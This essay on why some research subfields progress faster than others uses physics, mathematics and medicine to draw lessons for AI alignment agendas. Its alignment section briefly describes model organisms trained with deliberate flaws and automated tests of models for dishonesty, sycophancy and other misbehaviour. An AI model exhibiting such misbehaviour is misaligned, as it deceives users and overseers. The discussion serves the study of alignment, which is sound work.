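# Why some research subfields stall while others thrive, and what this implies for AI alignment agendas

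## What progress and stalling mean, and the three alignment agendas

Some areas of research advance much faster than others, and the difference can last for decades even between areas whose researchers took the same courses and use similar equipment. In *Strong Inference*, Platt (1964) guessed that some fields were moving perhaps ten times as fast as others, though he granted that nobody could measure the difference accurately. The fast fields he had in mind were molecular biology and high-energy physics. Scientists usually explained such gaps by the tractability of the subject, the quality of the people or the size of the grants. Platt thought these factors were important but inadequate as explanations, and he attributed the gaps mostly to a habit of testing rival hypotheses against each other.

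The same question now applies to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, or what is good. Researchers approach it in very different ways, and funders and newcomers have to choose among them without knowing which will work. The history of other subfields might help them choose, if the features that accompanied fast progress could be recognized before the progress happened. It could also mislead them, because a subfield can make fast progress towards something nobody needed.

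### Why compare neighbours

A subfield, such as high-energy physics, is a group of researchers within a larger discipline who share a set of problems, methods and standards of success. The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn called what such a group shares a "disciplinary matrix". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) lists exemplary solved problems among the matrix's components. Students learn from these problems what a solution should look like.

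*Why Some Sciences Achieve More Rapid Progress* (Spescha, 2026) compares the natural and engineering sciences with the social sciences and attributes the large gap in their progress to how each can test its ideas. That may well be right, but physics and sociology also differ in almost everything else, including their age, mathematics, budgets, who studies them and who objects to the results. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

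Two subfields of one discipline have far more in common. Their members often come out of the same departments, apply to the same funders and publish in overlapping journals. If one subfield advances quickly while the other stalls, their shared training and institutions are unlikely to explain the difference, which leaves fewer possible explanations. The comparison is still not a controlled experiment, because neighbouring subfields compete for the same students. Able students may go where progress is already happening, so a difference in talent can be a result of progress as well as a cause.

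### What counts as progress

Science can progress through a series of false theories, which makes it hard to define progress as the discovery of truths. Dellsén's *Scientific Progress* illustrates this with theories of the atom. John Dalton held that atoms were indivisible. J. J. Thomson found electrons inside them and thought they were spread through a positively charged substance. Ernest Rutherford proposed that most of an atom's mass was in a small nucleus, and Niels Bohr proposed that the electrons could have only certain fixed energies. All of these theories are, strictly speaking, false, yet almost everyone would agree that each improved on the one before. Philosophers have four main accounts of what improved.

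The first is closeness to the truth, an idea that Karl Popper proposed and Ilkka Niiniluoto developed. Each theory T gets a score Tr(T, C\*) between 0 and 1 for how well it matches C\*, the complete true description of the world. Science progresses when scientists replace a theory with one that scores higher. Nobody knows C\*, so scientists can only estimate a theory's score by averaging the scores it would have in each possible world, weighted by that world's probability given the evidence. Apparent progress can therefore differ from real progress. A standing objection is that the score depends on the language the theories are written in, so the same change of theory can raise the score in one language and lower it in another.

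Kuhn and Larry Laudan instead judged progress by how well theories solve problems. For Laudan, a theory improves on another if it solves more problems, or more important ones, and leaves fewer open, as judged by the researchers' own tradition. For example, Bohr's model of the atom explained why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, which Rutherford's could not. Critics have focused on the fact that this standard doesn't require a theory to be true. In the fourteenth century, Nicole Oresme wrongly believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. A theory that explained how would have solved a problem by Oresme's standards, but Alexander Bird denies that it would have been progress.

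In Bird's own account, science progresses when knowledge accumulates. Knowledge has to be true, believed and backed by evidence, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Dellsén argues instead that science progresses when understanding increases, meaning that scientists grasp how to correctly explain or reliably predict more of the world than before. On this view, they don't yet need good evidence for the explanation.

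These last two views differ on Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jitter of tiny grains in a liquid. The explanation relied on the kinetic theory of heat, which was still highly speculative. Dellsén counts it as progress immediately. On Bird's account, it counts only once there was evidence for it, which Jean Perrin's measurements supplied a few years later. The dispute hardly matters for judging whether the physics of 1915 was ahead of the physics of 1900.

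Spescha argues more generally that the rival accounts of progress would probably lead to the same conclusion wherever the difference in progress is large. Comparing natural with social science is an easy case, but for neighbouring subfields the argument holds only if one has clearly made much more progress than the other.

As a working definition, a subfield makes progress when its researchers solve problems that they set themselves and other people can build on the solutions. The first condition comes from Kuhn and Laudan. The second is meant to exclude false solutions like the goat's blood, which tend to fail when somebody tries to use them. It won't exclude all of them, because a whole community can build on a mistake for years.

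This definition measures how fast a subfield moves, not whether it moves towards the goal that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a traveller. Someone who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki can measure success by the distance from Helsinki, but someone who wants to reach San Francisco has to know how far away San Francisco still is. Counting solved problems is like measuring the distance from Helsinki, and in much of pure mathematics that is enough. Alignment has a goal outside the research itself, so people also judge it by whether it helps with practical problems. Mills (2023), in The New Atlantis' *What Does “Scientific Progress” Mean, Anyway?*, calls this way of judging a science the Baconian model, after Francis Bacon.

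### Stalls and their look-alikes

A stall is a long period in which effort continues but the problems the subfield set itself are not solved and its results are not built on. The vortex atom is a fair example. In 1867 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted whirls in the ether, the medium that physicists then believed to fill space. British mathematicians worked on the idea for about two decades. They never managed to derive the spectrum of a single element, and little of the theory survived in later atomic physics. (Peter Guthrie Tait's tables of knots, drawn up for the purpose, did better: they helped to start the mathematical theory of knots.)

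A completed subfield can look stalled because it also produces few new results. In the 1870s, the young Max Planck asked a teacher about a career in physics and was told that only some "specks of dust and bubbles" remained to be cleared up. As Mills points out in The New Atlantis, the advice was fairly sound for classical physics, whose major problems were mostly solved. But the teacher mistook the end of classical physics for the end of physics, and Planck went on to start quantum theory.

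In a slow start, the main problem stays unsolved for a long time, but the work accumulates. Joseph Weber began building gravitational-wave detectors in the 1960s, and physicists did not make a confirmed detection until 2015. Over that period the instruments became far more sensitive, and each generation of builders learned from the one before, but a count of detections would have missed this progress.

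Falling out of fashion also differs from stalling, because researchers leave before the problems are settled. Doctors began treating infections with bacteriophages, viruses that kill bacteria, around 1919. Most Western researchers dropped the approach once antibiotics became available in the 1940s, while researchers in Soviet Georgia continued, and interest returned when bacteria became resistant to antibiotics. Phage therapy in the West had not stalled in the sense used here, because hardly any Western researchers were still working on it.

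Counts of papers and citations cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers in a stalled subfield still have to publish, and they cite one another, so both counts may keep rising. The counts fall both when a subfield completes its work and when it goes out of fashion. A subfield may produce few papers for years because it is starting slowly or because there is nothing in it to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such indicators ignore the papers' content. A citation shows that a publication influenced other researchers, but it may have led them in the wrong direction. Nicholas Rescher suggested that the number of important papers is about the square root of the total, or 100 out of 10,000, but even if he is right, this doesn't identify the important ones.

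Platt called some of the work published in journals "busywork" and complained that equipment, calculations and lectures "become ends in themselves". To find out whether that has happened, someone who knows the subject has to read the work and ask what it solved. The people best able to judge this usually work in the subfield, so they have a stake in the answer.

### The three alignment agendas

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts those weights over many examples until the network's outputs score well on a chosen measure. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed score that researchers use to compare models. Because nobody writes a network's goals into it by hand, researchers can't simply look them up, and much of alignment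 research starts from that difficulty.

An agenda is a line of research defined by a goal, a method and an account of how success would help. Three alignment agendas differ enough to make a useful comparison.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained network, based on its weights and internal activity. Nanda (2025), in *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, calls it an empirical science and advises newcomers to begin with throwaway projects of one to five days, then work in sprints of one or two weeks. Nanda also suggests making a new plot every few minutes where the experiments allow it, and changing approach after two hours of learning nothing.

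In one of Nanda's exercises, for example, the researcher has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, feeds them all to a small network and records the activity at a middle layer. Subtracting the sad average from the happy average gives a list of numbers called a "steering vector". The researcher then adds this vector to the network's activity while it writes, and uses another model to rate whether the text has become happier. If it has, the vector is connected to happiness in some way, though this test doesn't establish exactly how.

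The ambitious goal is to describe the network's internal algorithm well enough to predict what the network will do in situations nobody has tried. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, likens this to having the circuit diagram. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has a more modest goal. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described the job as "model biology", which means examining worrying behaviour in real systems to find out whether it is a cause for concern.

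Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals, optimisation and abstraction are. Its researchers want their results to hold for systems far more capable than today's. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes the work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. John Wentworth, one of ten researchers interviewed for Nonlinear's *What is it like doing AI safety work*, could spend a whole day at a whiteboard on one problem while a colleague asked for examples and clarifications. Wentworth estimated that these questions made the theoretical work two to five times as productive.

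Altair does not plan experiments, because the powerful agents in question do not exist, building one to study it would be too dangerous, and present models do not, in Altair's view, show the phenomenon. Altair's precedent is Alan Turing, who worked out a general theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments. A comparable success would be an exact definition of, say, a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down, together with theorems that help engineers build one. *Our research agenda*, from Altair's group Dovetail, also includes the more immediate aim of turning the informal arguments that AI threatens human survival into formal ones.

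Empirical alignment covers work that trains, tests and audits existing models to find and reduce misbehaviour. *Tips for empirical alignment research* (Perez, 2024) describes a daily cycle in which a researcher runs an experiment overnight, reads the results in the morning, decides what to try next, writes the code, and starts it running before going home. Anything that takes more than about 16 hours doesn't fit this cycle. Quick tests come first, so a researcher might send a chat model between 10 and 100 messages before training anything. Some projects begin with a model organism, which is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding or removing it. A whole project takes months. In the Nonlinear interviews, from around 2022, Perez allowed one month to choose the question, one to six months to get something working, and another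 month for the final experiments and the paper.

AI systems now run parts of this cycle themselves. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), the company's model Claude searched the literature, proposed methods, trained other models and tested them for each of ten kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect score it closed. For instance, a method that raised a model's score on honesty tests from 60 to 90 out of 100 would have closed 75% of the gap. Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96%, depending on the misbehaviour. The goal, however, is a model that behaves as well in use as it does on the tests, and Anthropic itself describes evaluations of this kind as only proxies for real-world misalignment.

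The agendas overlap. Interpretability researchers also run experiments, and empirical researchers borrow interpretability tools. Claude, for example, used steering of the kind in Nanda's exercise to produce cleaner training examples for making models less sycophantic, that is, less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. The interpretability company Goodfire lists a February 2026 study that uses features found inside a network as rewards, to reduce the false statements the network makes up. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes a strand of work that applies lightweight tools to concrete safety problems, with feedback from proxy tasks, instead of attempting complete reverse-engineering. Researchers also move between agendas. Alex Turner, another of Nonlinear's interviewees, specialised in whiteboard theory before turning to experiments.

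The most useful way to tell the two experimental agendas apart is by what the researchers would accept as a result. Nanda complains that most machine-learning research defines progress as making a number go up, without explaining why it went up. Showing that a steering vector lowers a dishonesty score is empirical alignment, and the work becomes interpretability when the team goes on to test what the vector represents.

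Agent foundations may not be a subfield yet. Altair, in *About this wiki*, calls it pre-paradigmatic and says that most of its researchers would accept very few statements about it without modification. They share a concern and, to some extent, a set of problems, but not a settled standard of success. A stall is therefore harder to identify there than in interpretability or empirical alignment, because researchers who disagree about what would count as a solution will also disagree about whether they have found one.

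## Feedback: how quickly and reliably errors show

Feedback is information from a trial that shows whether an idea was wrong and, ideally, by how much. Researchers who rarely get it may build on a mistake for years instead of dropping it early. Platt and Spescha both treat feedback as central to fast progress, but Platt thinks it depends mostly on how researchers work, while Spescha thinks it depends on what they work on.

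### Platt's strong inference

Platt's procedure begins with a list of rival explanations for the same fact. The researcher designs an experiment in which every possible outcome would rule out at least one of them, runs it carefully enough to get a clean result, and draws up a new list from the explanations that remain. Platt compared this to climbing a tree, with the experiment's result determining which branch to take at each fork.

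One of Platt's examples is the 1958 experiment in which Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl asked what happens to the two strands of a DNA molecule when a cell divides. The strands might stay together while the cell builds an entirely new molecule. They might separate, so that each new molecule contains one old strand and one new one. Or they might break into pieces scattered across both molecules. Meselson and Stahl grew bacteria on a heavy form of nitrogen, moved them to ordinary nitrogen and measured the density of the bacteria's DNA as they multiplied. After one division all the DNA had an intermediate density, so the old strands could not have stayed together. After two divisions half of it was intermediate and half was light, which ruled out scattered pieces.

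Having several hypotheses also helps researchers to be honest, because it is easier to give up one of several ideas than the only one. Platt took this point from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who had warned that people with a single explanation grow fond of it and start forcing the facts to fit it.

Platt's article became very popular, but its historical claim is weak. O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, object that Platt never showed that successful sciences used the method more often than others did. They add that closer histories of some of his examples do not support the claim that the scientists worked this way, and that other important advances came from different methods. Even Fudge, a biologist who gives the article to every new lab member, accepts that sequencing the human genome did not require strong inference.

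There are also logical problems. Nobody can list every possible explanation, so the true one may be missing. An experiment also tests a hypothesis only together with many assumptions about the equipment and the background theory, and any of these could be at fault when a prediction fails. Platt's article contains an unintended example. It concludes that physicists must reject a branch of particle theory because experiments had not found the particles it predicted, which would have a third of the usual electric charge. Those particles, now known as quarks, do exist, but they stay bound inside larger particles such as protons, so searches for loose ones find nothing.

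*Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?* (McDonald, 1992) reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to get near the truth than people who ran simple tests of a false hypothesis. Laboratory puzzles differ a lot from molecular biology, so this is limited evidence about real science, but it is more direct than what Platt offered for the opposite view.

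### Spescha's six conditions

Spescha does not blame scientists in slow fields for their habits, and instead lists six properties that test results need to have.

The first three concern quality. Results have to be true, or in statistical terms unbiased, because results that consistently err in one direction lead researchers to correct their theory in the wrong direction. They have to be certain, meaning that they stay the same when a minor detail of the set-up changes. Otherwise researchers can't tell whether a new result reflects the idea they are testing or a different batch of chemicals. And they have to be detailed, because researchers learn more about what to change from knowing how far a prediction missed than from knowing only that it was wrong.

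The other three concern quantity. Results have to arrive fast, since each trial builds on the one before. A programmer can test an algorithm almost instantly and a chemist often waits hours or days, but a medical trial may take years and some particle physics experiments take decades. Trials also have to be cheap, or nobody will run the promising ones. And many groups have to be able to run them in parallel, so that they can repeat and extend one another's work.

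The speed and quality of feedback often depend on each other. Malina's *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* gives the example of a cell culture that fails to grow. The cause may be a badly prepared medium, an ingredient added at the wrong time or even vibration from building work next door. Each round of experiments takes days and may eliminate only one cause, while a software engineer with a similarly unexplained failure can start testing causes within minutes. Malina also cites a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein that people develop sound intuitions where feedback is fast and clear, and unsound ones where it is slow and noisy. If so, researchers in fields with slow feedback also get less practice at guessing which experiment to try next.

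Spescha calls all six conditions necessary, meaning that a field will progress slowly or not at all if any one of them is too weak, and strength in another can only partly make up for it. This is plausible, but Spescha does not say how weak is too weak. Without a threshold, anyone explaining a stall afterwards can find some condition that the field failed to meet.

Spescha thinks the best feedback comes from technologies that visibly work or fail. A statistical analysis produces numbers even if the researcher has chosen the wrong model, and the output may not reveal the mistake, whereas an aeroplane with a serious design error doesn't fly. Success is also more informative than failure. After a crash, the engineers still have to find out which of many assumptions was false, but a successful flight shows that all the assumptions that mattered were at least roughly right. It can also settle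 an argument that theory alone would have left open.

How much a working device proves depends on the test conditions. Spescha recommends testing either an extreme case or a broadly representative one. An aeroplane that flies on a calm day may not fly in a storm, and a convenient measure of success can mislead in the same way.

### How accuracy trades against speed

A simple model shows how far fast feedback can make up for noise. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true and each trial independently identifies it with probability q. Each result then multiplies the odds on the hypothesis it favours by q/(1 − q). At q = 0.9, a correct result multiplies the odds on the true hypothesis by 9, and an incorrect one divides them by 9.

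Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions. A right verdict adds ln(q/(1 − q)) to the evidence for the truth, and a wrong one subtracts the same amount. Since right verdicts come with probability q and wrong ones with probability 1 − q, the expected evidence from one trial is

(2q − 1) ln(q/(1 − q)).

Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes ln 99 (about 4.6) units of evidence, so the number of trials needed is roughly 4.6 divided by the expected evidence per trial.

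| Chance of a right verdict (q) | Expected evidence per trial | Trials needed for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.020 | 229 |
| 0.6 | 0.081 | 57 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 5.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.76 | 2.6 |

A group that runs one accurate trial a year (q = 0.9) therefore needs about 2.6 years, while a group that runs a noisy trial every week (q = 0.55) needs 229 weeks, or about 4.4 years. In practice, the lead of right verdicts over wrong ones must be a whole number. At q = 0.9, a lead of two gives odds of only 81 to 1, so the first group needs a lead of three, which takes 3.7 trials on average and still lets it finish first. If the second group ran its trials daily, it would finish in under eight months. Improving its trials from q = 0.55 to 0.6 would help almost as much as running them four times as often.

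All this assumes that the errors are independent. Repeating a trial doesn't remove a fault that every trial shares. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a flaw in the apparatus makes the results look exactly as they would if the first hypothesis were true. If the odds on that hypothesis start out even, no number of repetitions can raise them above 20 to 1, because the flaw would explain a thousand agreeing results as well as it explains one. Going further requires a different apparatus or some way to find the flaw.

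In 2011, the OPERA collaboration timed neutrinos, particles that pass easily through rock, on their way from Geneva to a laboratory under an Italian mountain. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The measurement used some 16,000 neutrinos, so chance was a very unlikely explanation, and a second run with a cleaner beam gave the same result. The team later found that a badly connected optical cable in its timing system had affected both runs.

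### Colliders and cold atoms

High-energy physics, the study of the smallest particles through energetic collisions, was a good example of fast feedback in the 1960s. Feedback was already fast in 1957, when Richard Garwin, Leon Lederman and Marcel Weinrich tested whether certain particle reactions would look the same in a mirror. By Platt's account, they thought of the experiment over supper, had rearranged their apparatus by midnight, and by four in the morning had found that the reactions would look different.

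Physicists completed the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles and every force except gravity, in the 1970s. It has passed nearly every test since but leaves large gaps. In *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, Canelli (2026) points out that the model cannot account for dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity, or explain why the universe contains so little antimatter. Theorists who work beyond the Standard Model try to fill these gaps, and testing many of their ideas requires a collider.

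Cold-atom physics is a good comparison because it belongs to the same discipline and uses the same quantum theory. Its researchers cool gases to within about a millionth of a degree of absolute zero. In 1995, physicists first made a Bose–Einstein condensate from such a gas, in which a large share of the atoms occupy a single quantum state and behave like one wave. Quantum-information physicists store and process information in similarly well-controlled atoms, light or electrical circuits.

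The two subfields differ enormously in how long an experiment takes. Physicists set out the case for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in 1984, according to *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* from CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's member states approved the machine in 1994, and the first collisions followed in 2009. In 2012, 28 years after setting out the case, physicists announced the LHC's main result, the discovery of the Higgs boson, which theorists had predicted in 1964.

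A cold-atom experiment makes a gas and destroys it by measuring it. Each cycle takes from a few seconds to a few minutes, according to *Experimental methods of ultracold atomic physics* (2011), and some studies repeat it thousands of times. Researchers have also worked on shortening the cycle. *Sub-second production of a quantum degenerate gas* (2020) reports making a condensate of 80,000 erbium atoms in 0.8 seconds, and *All-optical production of Bose-Einstein condensates with 2 Hz repetition rate* (2024) reports making more than two rubidium condensates a second. Building a new machine can still take a doctoral student years, but once it runs, a physicist can often test a new idea by changing the lasers or magnetic fields.

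Although the LHC also produces events very quickly, with about 1.5 billion collisions a second in its two largest detectors, information about energies it can't reach is scarce. Physicists can analyze the existing data in many new ways, but testing a theory that predicts a particle too heavy for the LHC requires a different collider.

CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the laboratory's own construction costs at 4.3 billion Swiss francs and the total cost of the detectors, which other institutions mostly paid for, at about 1.5 billion. The first stage of the proposed successor, the Future Circular Collider, would cost 15 billion and start in the mid-2040s. It would collide electrons with their antiparticles to make precise measurements. A second stage, with up to eight times the LHC's energy, would follow in the 2070s. Scientific American reports that the feasibility study alone cost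 113 million francs.

A university group can build a cold-atom machine with its research grants. For example, *A compact single-chamber apparatus for Bose-Einstein condensation of 87Rb* (2012) describes a simple design that makes condensates of more than 300,000 atoms, comparable to those of most larger set-ups. In one version, an inexpensive diode laser could replace the costlier lasers that groups had used. Many laboratories can therefore check one another's results, whereas particle physicists worldwide share one LHC.

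Since about 1980, experiments in particle physics have found the W and Z bosons (1983), the top quark (1995) and the Higgs boson, all of which the Standard Model already required. The main surprise was the discovery around 1998 that neutrinos have mass, which the original model did not include. When CERN switched the LHC off in June 2026 for an upgrade lasting until 2030, it listed more than 85 new hadrons (particles made of quarks) among its achievements. For new particles beyond the Standard Model, it could list only the ranges of mass and other properties that experiments had ruled out.

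Some of these negative results were decisive. The simplest theory uniting the three forces of the Standard Model predicted that protons would occasionally decay. In the early 1980s physicists watched thousands of tonnes of water for such decays, saw none, and abandoned that theory. Supersymmetry, which predicts a heavier partner for every known particle, is harder to exclude because theorists can revise it to predict even heavier partners. Each negative result rules out some versions but may provide very little evidence about whether supersymmetry is true at any energy.

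Experiments have settled questions far more often in cold-atom and quantum-information physics. In 1988 William Phillips's group cooled sodium atoms to about 40 millionths of a degree above absolute zero, although the accepted theory put the minimum at 240 millionths. Theorists found the missing mechanism within about a year. In 2002 physicists watched the atoms in a condensate switch between flowing freely and locking into a regular pattern, as theory had predicted. In 2024 researchers at Google showed that a quantum memory became more reliable as they enlarged its error-correcting code, as theorists had predicted in the 1990s.

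Quick experiments did not protect the whole subfield from error. In 2018 a group in Delft published a paper reporting strong evidence for Majorana states, which might make quantum computers more robust. The group retracted the paper in 2021, after other physicists obtained the full data and found that the published selection of data made the evidence look stronger than it was.

Lack of money doesn't explain the difference. When governments approved the LHC, The Independent reported that CERN already cost about a billion francs a year to run. The European Union's Quantum Flagship, which started in 2018, has a budget of about a billion euros over ten years, though national programmes and companies add much more. Funding can still determine whether there is any feedback at all. The US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas in 1993, and Canelli thinks it would probably have found the Higgs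 boson years earlier.

Particle physicists also kept their ability to test rival hypotheses. Their results remain accurate and detailed, and two separate collaborations found the Higgs boson with different detectors. Platt thought high costs were good for the field because they forced groups to debate each experiment in advance. But costs and delays kept growing, and good habits didn't help when nobody could build the decisive experiments. This fits Spescha's account better than Platt's.

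The change in scale also affected what physicists were likely to notice. Platt praised electronic circuits that discarded irrelevant events before anyone looked at them. Spescha, drawing on Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic, argues that automatic detection now makes anomalies harder to spot, and that huge investments push physicists towards confirming what they expect.

However, theorists working beyond the Standard Model may have a harder task than cold-atom physicists, even with equally good feedback. They are looking for unknown laws, while cold-atom physicists mostly study what known laws imply for systems they can control. The change within high-energy physics is better evidence than the gap between the two subfields, although difficulty may also have played a part there if the easier discoveries came first.

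### String theory without new data

String theory is even harder to test. It replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings and would unite gravity with the other forces. In most versions its distinctive effects appear at energies around a million billion times higher than the LHC's.

The physicist Lee Smolin argued in *The Trouble with Physics* (2006) that decades of work on string theory had produced no new prediction that a feasible experiment could test. The theory also seems to allow an enormous number of possible universes, often put at 10 to the power of 500, so an unexpected observation might mean only that we live in a different universe from the one theorists had assumed. Sabine Hossenfelder complains more broadly in *Lost in Math* (2018) that theorists without data judged ideas by their beauty, and she sees no reason why beautiful theories should be more likely to be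 true. Spescha cites the same book for the point that some areas of particle physics have had no relevant new data for decades.

The philosopher Richard Dawid replied in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that scientists can have reasons to trust a theory before they test it, though he does not claim that these reasons can replace experiments. In string theory's case, he argued, physicists have searched hard for another theory that does the same job and have not found one. String theory has also explained things it was not designed to explain. Its inventors wanted to describe the force inside atomic nuclei, and the mathematics turned out to contain gravity. Physicists had similar reasons to expect the Higgs boson, and they were right.

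These arguments give some support for continuing, but much weaker support than a test would. The people who judge whether an alternative exists have often spent their careers on the theory, so they may share a bias. Smolin, who works on a rival theory of quantum gravity, thinks there is an alternative. The arguments also have a mixed track record. The elegant theory that predicted proton decay failed, and so did Kelvin's vortex atom, which also gave a piece of mathematics an unexpected use.

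String theorists' better reply is that other people use some of their results. In 1991 Philip Candelas and colleagues used string theory to count certain curves on a six-dimensional shape and got 317,206,375. Two mathematicians, Geir Ellingsrud and Stein Arild Strømme, had calculated 2,682,549,425 by conventional means. They then found a mistake in their computer program, and the corrected number matched the physicists'. Mathematicians later proved the general formula, and an area of geometry grew out of this work.

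In 1997 Juan Maldacena proposed that a theory of gravity inside a certain kind of space is equivalent to a quantum theory without gravity on the space's boundary, a relation physicists call holographic. They have checked it in many special cases and used it to study black holes and very hot nuclear matter. But the space in Maldacena's proposal is curved differently from our universe, whose expansion is accelerating. Successful checks therefore support the proposed equivalence but don't show that the world is made of strings.

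By the definition used here, string theory has stalled on its original goal of explaining the known particles and forces, but not as mathematics, because mathematicians and other physicists keep building on it. It progressed in areas where people could show that a number was wrong.

### Mathematics and the limits of proof

Pure mathematicians rarely run experiments and still make steady progress, which is hard to explain if experiments are essential. They get their feedback from proofs. If a proof contains an error, a competent reader can usually point to the line where it goes wrong, and readers in different countries can check it at the same time with little more than their attention.

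Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. While checking the manuscript, Nick Katz asked about a step that turned out to have a serious gap. Wiles repaired it in 1994 with help from Richard Taylor. The problem had been open for more than 350 years, but the error in the proof was found within months. Computer programs can now check every step of a proof written in a formal language, including proofs that AI systems produce.

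The system sometimes fails. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted a proof of another famous conjecture, the abc conjecture, that was so long and unusual that few people could follow it. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix identified what they considered a fatal gap. Mochizuki rejected the criticism, and a journal published the proof in 2021 while most specialists remained unconvinced.

Mathematics meets Spescha's six conditions fairly well without testing any physical object, which suggests that the conditions matter more than the experiments that usually satisfy them. Spescha observes that a bad aeroplane will not fly, but nothing comparable stops a scientist from producing a false theory. In mathematics, the rules of proof provide much of this missing check.

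A proof, however, shows only that a conclusion follows from its definitions and assumptions. To use a theorem outside mathematics, people also need to know whether its definitions fit the thing they care about, and no proof can settle that alone. Alan Turing's 1936 definition of computation is a successful case. Alonzo Church and others had defined computation in very different ways, and mathematicians proved that the definitions picked out the same functions. Turing also argued from what a person does when calculating with pencil and paper, and no later computing device has required a change to the definition. Together, these are strong evidence that the definition fits, though not a proof.

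A proof can mislead researchers if one of its assumptions is unjustified, as John von Neumann's 1932 theorem about quantum mechanics did. For many measurements, quantum theory predicts only the probability of each outcome, and some physicists suspected that hidden properties of the particles fixed the outcome in advance. Von Neumann proved that this was impossible under certain assumptions, and many physicists took the question as settled. Grete Hermann pointed out in 1935 that one of the assumptions was unjustified for theories with hidden properties, but hardly anybody noticed. David Bohm published a working theory of this kind in 1952, and John Bell explained in 1966 why the theorem did not exclude it. Checking the steps of the proof more carefully would not have exposed the problem, because they were valid.

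Bell had meanwhile worked out that any theory in which hidden properties fix the outcomes, and distant measurements cannot influence each other, must obey a numerical limit that quantum mechanics violates. Physicists could test this, and experiments from 1972 onwards found violations of the limit. In 2015 several groups each closed the main remaining loopholes in a single experiment. Bohm's theory survived because it allows distant measurements to influence each other.

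## Tractability: whether present tools can move the problem

Tractability is how far added effort is likely to advance a problem, given present tools and knowledge. Good feedback helps only if researchers have something promising to test. Suppose someone forgets the combination of a lock with eight dials. Each attempt gives instant, perfectly reliable feedback, but there are 100 million combinations, so at five seconds per attempt the search would take about eight years on average. If they remember that the combination was a date from the past hundred years, the search takes about a day. The feedback is equally good in both cases, but the second problem is far more tractable.

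An intractable problem may still be solvable in principle. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars were made of. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element has its own pattern of bright or dark lines in a spectrum, and Kirchhoff used the lines in sunlight to identify elements in the Sun. Other problems are impossible as stated, so new tools won't help. Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that some angles can't be divided into three equal parts with only a compass and an unmarked ruler.

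Neglected problems may be quite tractable. *On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) attributes slow progress on some tropical diseases largely to neglect, because drug companies expected little profit in poor countries. But neglect doesn't explain why breast cancer, despite heavy research spending, remained so much harder to cure than testicular cancer.

People often learn how tractable a problem was only after somebody has solved it. This makes the idea easy to abuse, since anyone can explain a past success or failure by how tractable the problem was. To predict progress, researchers need signs of tractability that they can check beforehand. The most plausible are a known cause, a system they can manipulate, and parts they can improve separately.

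Knowing a disease's cause does not settle whether doctors can treat it. *How Medical Know-how Progresses* (Nelson, 2007) gives the example of cystic fibrosis. Geneticists identified the faulty gene in 1989, but nearly two decades later there was still no cure, and doctors had found most of the effective treatments by trial and error. Drugs that correct the faulty protein in most patients arrived only in 2019, and patients have to keep taking them. Doctors have also made progress without knowing the cause. James Lind's 1747 trial on sailors showed that citrus fruit helped against scurvy, but chemists did not isolate vitamin C until around 1930.

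### Nelson on technique and understanding

Nelson divides practical knowledge into technique (what practitioners do) and understanding (what they know about why it works). The two develop together, because a new technique raises puzzles for scientists, and their answers suggest how to improve it. The invention of the transistor, for instance, gave materials scientists interesting problems and gave others a reason to fund their work. Where the science is strong, inventors can recognize many dead ends in advance and test designs cheaply in a wind tunnel, pilot plant or computer model before building the real thing.

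Nelson and Edward Wolff had found that technology advanced faster in industries that drew on strong sciences. To explain why some sciences are stronger than others, Nelson tentatively suggests that a strong applied science develops where people can experiment on the practice itself. They need to be able to generate variations on a technique, evaluate which ones work better, and copy those elsewhere. Practice can then improve even when nobody understands why, as happened with scurvy.

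Evaluating a variation means getting feedback on it, but generating and copying variations are separate abilities. To generate a useful variation, practitioners must be able to change one thing deliberately while controlling the rest. Others can copy it only if the practitioners can describe what they did and it still works for other people in other places.

Nelson illustrates the theory by comparing medicine with education. Both try to help individuals, who take part in the process themselves. But many medical treatments are substances, and almost anyone can follow an instruction to drink lime juice. The effect doesn't depend much on who gives the instruction, and researchers can often test a substance on animals first. Good teaching, by contrast, consists largely of skills that teachers can't fully put into words. Its results depend on a child's classmates and home life, and may take years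 to appear. Methods that worked in an experimental school have therefore often failed elsewhere.

Even a well-tested intervention can be hard to reproduce at scale. Between 1985 and 1989, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 pupils to classes of different sizes and found that those in small classes learned more. When California reduced class sizes statewide from 1996, its schools had to hire many inexperienced teachers, and the benefits were much harder to detect.

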